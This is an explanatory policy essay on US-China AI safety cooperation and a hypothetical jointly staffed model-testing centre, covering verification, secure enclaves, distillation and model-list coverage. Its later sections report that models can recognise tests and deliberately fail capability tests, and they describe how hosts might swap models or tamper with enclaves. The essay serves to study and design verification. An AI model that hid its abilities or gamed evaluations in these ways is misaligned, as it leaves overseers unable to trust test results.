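Governments on better terms than the United States and China have already tried joint testing. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government bodies that study and test AI. The members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They examined its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages and whether it invented facts when asked to answer from a supplied text.

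Singapore led two larger exercises in 2025. In one, teams from several countries tested whether two models would refuse harmful requests in ten languages, including Mandarin. In the other, they tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking, and British staff led the hacking tests. The teams worked mainly from their own institutes and compared their results, so these joint tests did not involve joint staffing.

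The teams had no reason to mislead one another, but their results did not always match. Small differences in settings and prompts changed the scores. In the language tests, human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the AI system grading the answers.

Chance can also produce a surprisingly large gap. Suppose two teams each draw 200 questions at random from the same large pool, and the model can answer 60% of the pool correctly. In 95% of such comparisons, the two scores will differ by no more than about:

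1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.096, or 9.6 percentage points

An American team that reported 55% and a Chinese team that reported 64% could therefore both be reporting honestly. They would have to agree beforehand on the questions, the settings and how large a difference to ignore. Otherwise, an ordinary discrepancy could turn into a dispute like the one over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk.

China does not belong to the network. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities and research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. In July 2026 China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its 29 founding members include Russia and Pakistan, according to *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast. If each group develops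 its own tests, American and Chinese results may become harder to compare.

### Can talks help without verification?

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, sees little point in asking China for commitments. He told Fox News that, unlike in the Cold War, "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He also said China had already rejected slowing down.

This is a strong objection to a promise to slow down, because a country that secretly broke the promise could gain a large advantage, and a joint team at a declared site would not see a training run elsewhere. The objection is much weaker against an exchange of test methods. If Chinese researchers explained how they had caught a model evading human control, American researchers could try the method on their own models and drop it if it failed, without having to trust Chinese intentions.

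In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel", which is built around exchanges of this kind. Each country would make its models safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and a binding agreement would be welcome but not required. Officials would trade warnings and testing methods through the government dialogue, and outside experts would discuss less sensitive subjects in unofficial meetings.

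Sheehan accepts that a test for a dangerous ability can also help someone build that ability. He would share techniques that strongly favour safety, such as a hypothetical one that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. This rule would be hard to apply because experts have no agreed way to measure safety or capability. If direct technical exchanges proved too risky, he would limit the talks to broader approaches to testing.

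Sheehan expects the talks to build each side's confidence in the other's understanding of AI risks, but not in its intentions. If Chinese officials said they were testing for a certain danger, American specialists could ask how. If the officials couldn't explain the test, they probably hadn't run it. A good explanation would be weaker evidence that they had, because a government could send well-informed people to the talks and then ignore their advice. Sheehan concedes that understanding a risk does not guarantee action.

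He also argues that without information, leaders in each country will assume that the other is sacrificing safety to win the race. That is plausible, though the talks could also confirm their fears. The safest use of the dialogue is to improve each country's own testing. American officials would make the mistake Sacks warns about if they relaxed their precautions because a Chinese delegation had been impressive.

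### What a tester could take home

Testing each other's models would carry a greater risk of theft. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The agencies said this had probably happened with "Chinese government awareness". Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation "groundless".

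Chinese testers with unrestricted access to an unreleased American model could collect answers for the same purpose. The Americans could limit the number of questions and keep all the answers on site. That would make large-scale copying much harder, but the testers would still know what the model could do and perhaps which questions brought out its most dangerous abilities.

A bill from Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley of California tries to avoid this problem. It would fund shared testing standards while barring the transfer of sensitive information. Common standards would be useful, given how much trouble allied teams had getting matching results. But a standard describes how to run a test without revealing how any model performed. The results most likely to reassure a rival, such as how well a model can break into computer networks, may be the ones officials consider too sensitive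 to share. Developers can also train a model to do well on a published test, so the two countries would need some secret questions and a way to decide who writes them.

Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to download, so American testers can already examine them without Beijing's permission. Most leading American models are closed, and Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in China. If each country let the other test its released models, Chinese officials would therefore learn much more than American officials would.

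The United States would gain mainly from seeing unreleased Chinese models or training records, which Beijing would be more reluctant to show. A formally equal exchange could look one-sided to Washington, much as the monitoring at Votkinsk came to look to Moscow.

The two countries could start by testing a model that anyone can download, as the allied institutes did. Neither would give up a secret, and distillation would not be an issue because both would already have the model. The exercise would show whether American and Chinese teams could agree on a result, but they would learn nothing about the models each country keeps private.

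### China's fear of being held back

Many Chinese officials and commentators suspect that American safety proposals are meant to keep China behind. Their suspicion is understandable. In his September essay calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, but he also wanted the United States to preserve its lead by slowing China's progress and keeping American restrictions on advanced chips. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and the state-run Global Times called his remarks a "Cold War playbook".

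Broadband Breakfast also quotes Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, as saying that the United States would have to show that its safety rules worked on its own companies before serious talks could begin. The White House accord is unlikely to satisfy this condition because it is voluntary.

China requires developers to register and test their models. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from how its regulators work, though he rejects much of what they enforce. He notes that the early rules dealt mainly with controlling information online, while safeguards for AI agents are still emerging. An American negotiator could therefore reply that a compulsory test is reassuring only if it covers the right dangers. Each government can fairly question the other's domestic rules, and the two could discuss those questions in the dialogue without visiting any laboratories.

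Others in China are more favourable. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI. A research centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects promising and said the May summit had put AI into a more pragmatic framework. By contrast, Asia Times (2026) described Chinese state media and commentators who believed Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They expected more American controls whatever happened. Chinese academics and retired officials have limited freedom to criticise their government's policy, so their optimism may partly reflect the official position.

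China also has security reasons to want American models tested. Chen Yixin, who heads its Ministry of State Security, warned in September that people with "ulterior motives" could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models against China's critical infrastructure. Chinese officials might value evidence that the safeguards on those models worked. But the same hacking ability would be useful to China's own intelligence services, so American officials would have reason to worry about what Chinese testers did with their findings.

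### A treaty with separate checks

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that goes much further than Sheehan's plan. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that advances towards superintelligence. The two countries would each keep their own verification effort alongside a common technical body.

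Separate efforts would answer part of Sacks's objection. If China obstructed the common body, the United States would still have its satellites and spies, and could treat the obstruction as a warning. The common body would offer on-site access that intelligence agencies may not have. The arrangement would not rule out secret work, so its value depends on how large a violation either country could hide. The treaty also comes closer than the other proposals to meeting Yuyuantantian's condition, because its limits would apply to American companies as well as Chinese ones.

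But the same limits would affect the two countries differently. The United States has better access to advanced chips, and analysts see China as slightly behind in the most capable models. A halt could preserve that lead, as Chinese critics fear. China would also have to accept close monitoring by a coalition it would lead with the United States, which restricts its chip purchases. An American promise to relax those restrictions might make the treaty more attractive to China, but Sheehan argues against trading chips for safety measures. He thinks a government that adopted such measures only as a concession would carry them out half-heartedly.

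Such a treaty has little support in Washington either. In the same week that he announced the joint guardrails, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

Sheehan's plan requires much less of both governments and could start with the dialogue they already have. He admits it may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. If dangerous systems are many years away, officials who begin by exchanging test methods may have time to work up to inspections. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before makes it riskier to count on having that time.

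## How a jointly staffed AI test centre would work

No rival developers or states have yet put their staff in one room to test an AI model. The centre described here is hypothetical, and any figures without a named source are invented.

Suppose two AI developers have each promised that, until they agree on extra safeguards, they will not use internally or sell to customers any model that can break into a company's computer network by itself. One developer, the host, lets a team test its models, and half of that team comes from its competitor, the visitor. Later the developers swap roles.

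### A test from start to finish

The developers first turn the promise into a question with a yes-or-no answer. They might ask whether a model can take control of a simulated company network in at least one of 20 attempts, with no human help and no more than $1,000 of computing. The test allows repeated attempts because a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail a single attempt 90% of the time but all 20 only about 12% of the time.

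The UK's AI Security Institute has run a similar test. It spent five months building a simulated network, which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median attempt cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which suggests the network was not too easy. The institute stressed that its results were a minimum estimate of what the models could do.

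The hypothetical test would go as follows:

1. Each developer secretly builds two simulated networks. It gives the other a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the files.
2. The host lists every model covered by the promise and hands over a fingerprint of each one's weights.
3. The visitors pick a model from the list. The host loads it, without its usual safeguards, onto machines with no outside connection.
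4. Two people from each developer check the fingerprints and start the tests. The model attacks each of the four networks 20 times.
5. A screen shows whether each attempt succeeded, but not how.
6. Both sides sign the record, add any comments and keep an original copy.

For a clean report, the model would have to fail on all four networks. If the developers used an average score, the host could lower it by building two networks that were almost impossible to break into. If one side refused to sign within three days, the record should go out anyway with that side's objection attached, so that neither side could block it the way Russia could stop the grain ships in Istanbul by withholding its consent.

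At the UK test's median cost, 80 attempts would come to about $13,000. Building the networks would cost far more, so both developers would want to keep theirs secret and reuse them.

### Remote, neutral or mixed?

The two developers could also test each other's models remotely, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, or hire a neutral tester.

| Design | What the rival learns | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
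| Remote cross-testing | How a model answers questions sent over the internet | The host sees the visitor's tests, and the visitor sees the model's full answers |
| Neutral tester | A conclusion that may draw on training records, but that the rival must take on trust | The tester's staff learn the host's secrets and may work with its competitors |
| Mixed team | Agreed results from tests it helped write, on machines it watched | The visitors learn about the host's site, staff and equipment, and could tamper with them |

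Remote testing is the cheapest option, but the visitor can't see which model is answering. When the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 block a cybersecurity request, an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic discloses this, but a dishonest host could make a similar switch secretly.

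A neutral tester can learn the most, because hosts will show it records they would never show a competitor. A mixed team learns less, but it lets the rival see for itself that the agreed test ran on the agreed machine. A centre could use both designs, with a neutral tester studying how the host trained the model and a mixed team repeating the most important test.

### Protecting the weights and the tests

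Visitors could not steal a model through its test results. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, while 80 yes-or-no results fit in 10 bytes. The danger is a visitor reaching the machine itself or recruiting one of the host's employees. The best protection is to keep visitors away from the hardware, ban personal electronics and have the host's staff work in pairs. A disloyal employee could still steal the weights, but that risk exists even without a test centre.

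The visitor also has secrets to protect. If the host copied the visitor's simulated networks, it could train its next model to do well, or deliberately badly, on them. Test material often leaks into training even when nobody intends it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of the 31 models it examined.

They also describe a possible solution, a secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer that encrypts the data it is working on so that the computer's owner can't read it. The enclave produces a signed statement of the software it is running, which both parties check before they send anything in. Each party also approves the other's code. A party can black out secret parts of its code if a program confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. The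 enclave then runs the test and releases the agreed result.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK institute used a public model and public questions as stand-ins for secret ones. In the 2026 pilot, which used real secrets, Google DeepMind supplied a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the nonprofit AVERI tested it with private prompts that no model had seen before.

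The pilot depended on AVERI's willingness to trust Google, which a suspicious rival might not share. The engineers could not run Gemini using only openly available software, so AVERI had to accept some code it could not inspect. Google also owned the cloud service and helped verify the enclave's signed statement.

Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical tampering, which a mixed team could help prevent. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks, disclosed in 2025, in which someone with physical access to a computer inserts a device between its memory and the memory slot and extracts secrets. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one widely used enclave design, explains that the design relies on whoever houses the computer not to do this.

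In the hypothetical centre, the host houses the computer and has a motive to read the visitors' tests. The visitors would make this much harder by watching the machine and sealing it overnight, which is the best technical reason for sending people instead of testing remotely. The host might still have fitted a device beforehand, so the visitors should choose the machine at random, as with an information barrier.

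### Copying and dangerous knowledge

Distillation would be a small risk under these rules. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each of the centre's 80 attempts involved 1,000 exchanges, the total would be 80,000, or 0.5% of 16 million. The visitors also would not see the text of those exchanges.

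Hiding the model's text matters more than limiting the number of attempts, because its step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable to anyone trying to copy the model. Visitors would still learn how capable the model was, but that would not be enough to copy it.

Hiding the text also keeps the visitors from learning how the attacks worked, but it makes disputes harder to settle. The host might say that the model got in through a mistake in the simulation that no real network would contain. One specialist from each side could then review that attempt without anyone else seeing it. The developers could also build the networks around software flaws that manufacturers have already fixed. A leaked method would then do less harm, but the test would show less about whether the model could find new flaws.

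No rule about transcripts can stop the visitors from also taking home a description of the test, which could help someone develop the ability it measures.

### Is it the right model?

A host has a reason to present one model for testing and use another. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) notes that the version that does best in an outside evaluation may not sell best. It suggests giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design.

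A fingerprint computed from a model's weights is harder to fake than an identifier that the host assigns, which is only as reliable as the host. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that an enclave compute this fingerprint during the test and again when the model is in use, so that an inspector can compare the two. It estimates that the method would take one to four years to develop.

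Fingerprints would also cause problems for honest developers, because they often change a model between outside testing and release, and even a harmless change produces a new fingerprint. The agreement would need to specify which changes required a new test. After release, visitors could also repeat some tests through the public service. The model's safeguards would probably block the hacking tests by then, so the visitors would have to compare its performance on harmless tasks.

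Even if the fingerprints match, the model may be more dangerous in use than it was in the test, because the same weights may achieve more with better software tools or more computing time. Testers should therefore give the model at least the tools and computing time that the host's own staff give it.

### Models the team never sees

The centre can test only the models on the host's list, and a developer's strongest model may not be the one it sells. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* points out that METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research referred to a later internal model than the one Anthropic released in November 2026.

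The clean-report calculation can show how much this matters. As before, the rival starts with a 10% suspicion that the host is violating the agreement, and a compliant host gets a clean report 95% of the time. Suppose the tests catch 90% of violations in the models the team sees, and the team sees 80% of the relevant models. If the offending model is equally likely to be any of them, a violator gets a clean report 28% of the time:

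1 − (0.90 × 0.80) = 0.28

(0.10 × 0.28) ÷ (0.10 × 0.28 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 3.2%

If the team sees only 30% of the models, a violator passes 73% of the time, and a clean report leaves suspicion at about 7.9%. The table shows the suspicion remaining after a clean report for tests of different quality.

| Violations caught in the models tested | Team sees 30% of models | Team sees 80% of models |
|---|---|---|
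| 50% | 9.0% | 6.6% |
| 90% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 7.6% | 2.3% |

With 30% coverage, making the tests perfect would lower suspicion only from 7.9% to 7.6%. Raising coverage to 80% with the same tests would lower it to 3.2%. At 80% coverage, even tests that miss half of all violations would lower suspicion more than perfect tests at 30%.

A team's chance of catching a violator is the quality of its tests multiplied by the share of models it can access, so improving whichever is lower helps more. A team with access to nearly every model but poor tests should spend its money on the tests.

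The calculation overstates the centre's effectiveness because a violator would not leave the choice of model to chance. If a violator could always keep the offending model off the list, a clean report would leave suspicion at its starting level of about 10%. The centre therefore needs some independent check on the list.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six possible sources of evidence on large-scale AI work:

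- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The three methods that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowers and interviews fit well with a test centre, since visitors could ask the host's engineers which models they had used that month. How well this works depends on how many employees know about a hidden model and how loyal they are.

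Researchers are also working on ways to locate AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one that measures how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from the server. But a chip's location doesn't reveal which models it is running.

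Intelligence agencies might notice a powerful secret model through its effects on an economy or an army. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that they could find it difficult to detect one used for AI research or for hacking, the capability the hypothetical centre is testing for.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

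Later models seem to notice more often that they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic found Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which describes more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as usual. But Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models changed their behaviour in some scenarios. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that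 declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

In the hypothetical centre, the main worry is that a model could deliberately fail to break in, by its own choice or because the host had trained it to. This would make a clean report weaker evidence, but a positive result would still stand, since a model that takes over the network has shown that it can. If half of the dangerous models hid their ability, tests that normally caught 90% of violations would catch 45%. With 80% coverage, a clean report would then leave suspicion at about 7.0% instead of 3.2%.

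More realistic tests would partly help, but a model may easily recognise isolated machines and simulated companies as tests. The team could also compare the test results with records of the model's everyday work. If the model found difficult software flaws for the host's engineers in March but failed to find simple ones for the visitors in April, the host would have to explain the difference.

Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. In one experiment, they trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. The host would probably not let a competitor do this, but might let a neutral tester. None of these methods can yet confirm that a model is performing as well as it can.

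### What rivals could build together

The centre would combine work that rivals can share fairly safely with work that is riskier to share. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four risks of cooperating on AI safety: making AI more capable in general, helping a rival catch up, exposing other national secrets and giving the rival a chance to do harm. They judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification research and writing shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluations.

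Joint testing is difficult because visitors may need privileged access to the test equipment and the model, and could tamper with either. A shared protocol is safer because it mostly records what both sides already know. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that OpenAI has called on the United States to lead work on global technical standards for frontier AI.

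Verification tools carry some risk too, since a partner could hide a flaw in them and later use it to fake a result. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations.

Two developers could open a simple version of the centre now, using isolated machines, seals, fingerprints and staff who watch each other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready to use. It also cites a judgement that the strictest AI audits, with short-notice visits, destructive hardware tests and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

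Enclaves are partly ready. They once worked only for models that fit on a single AI chip, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that also encrypt the links between chips. The largest models need many such systems working together, which Trask and colleagues list as future work. A device that records all data entering and leaving a computing cluster could help detect theft and undeclared work, but it is still only a schematic design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026).

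### Two companies under one government

Two American companies could run the centre with far less risk than two rival states, because a company whose secrets were stolen could sue. The US government could also require each company to list its models and punish it for leaving one out, which would bring more models under the centre's coverage than the visitors could by asking.

But the same companies can already use neutral testers, who see more and raise fewer competition problems than a mixed team would. Elon Musk proposed in September 2026 that competing laboratories review one another's models before release, according to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. Paying subscribers filed an antitrust suit that month, after company leaders spoke in favour of slowing down together. A mixed team testing unreleased models would give such plaintiffs more grounds for complaint.

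For two companies, a neutral tester is therefore the better main arrangement. A mixed team could supplement it when the host has redacted the evidence for a finding and a rival doubts that finding. The rival's engineers could then watch one decisive test instead of relying on the tester's report. The companies could try this first on a model already on sale, which would reveal little about their plans.

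### Two rival states

Seeing the test for themselves would matter more to the United States and China than to two companies, because the two countries have no common court and no agreed neutral tester. But every difficulty would also be worse, because a state can tamper with chips before they reach the test site, send intelligence officers as testers and keep a model in a secret data centre.

Coverage is the most serious problem. If two states let each other test only a few declared models, they would be at the low end of the table, where even perfect tests change little.

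Reliability would be a safer first subject for the centre than hacking because the results would be much less useful to an intelligence service. It is also a concern that both countries share. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Its analysis ended in mid-2024, before the change of administration in Washington, so it is only a rough guide to current overlap.

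If the two governments began by testing the reliability of a model that anyone can download, a mixed team could rehearse the full procedure, including sealed tests, a jointly inspected enclave and a signed record. Each government could also let its own experts try to cheat the system and report how they did it. Hacking tests on unreleased models should wait until each country has a credible way to check the other's list.
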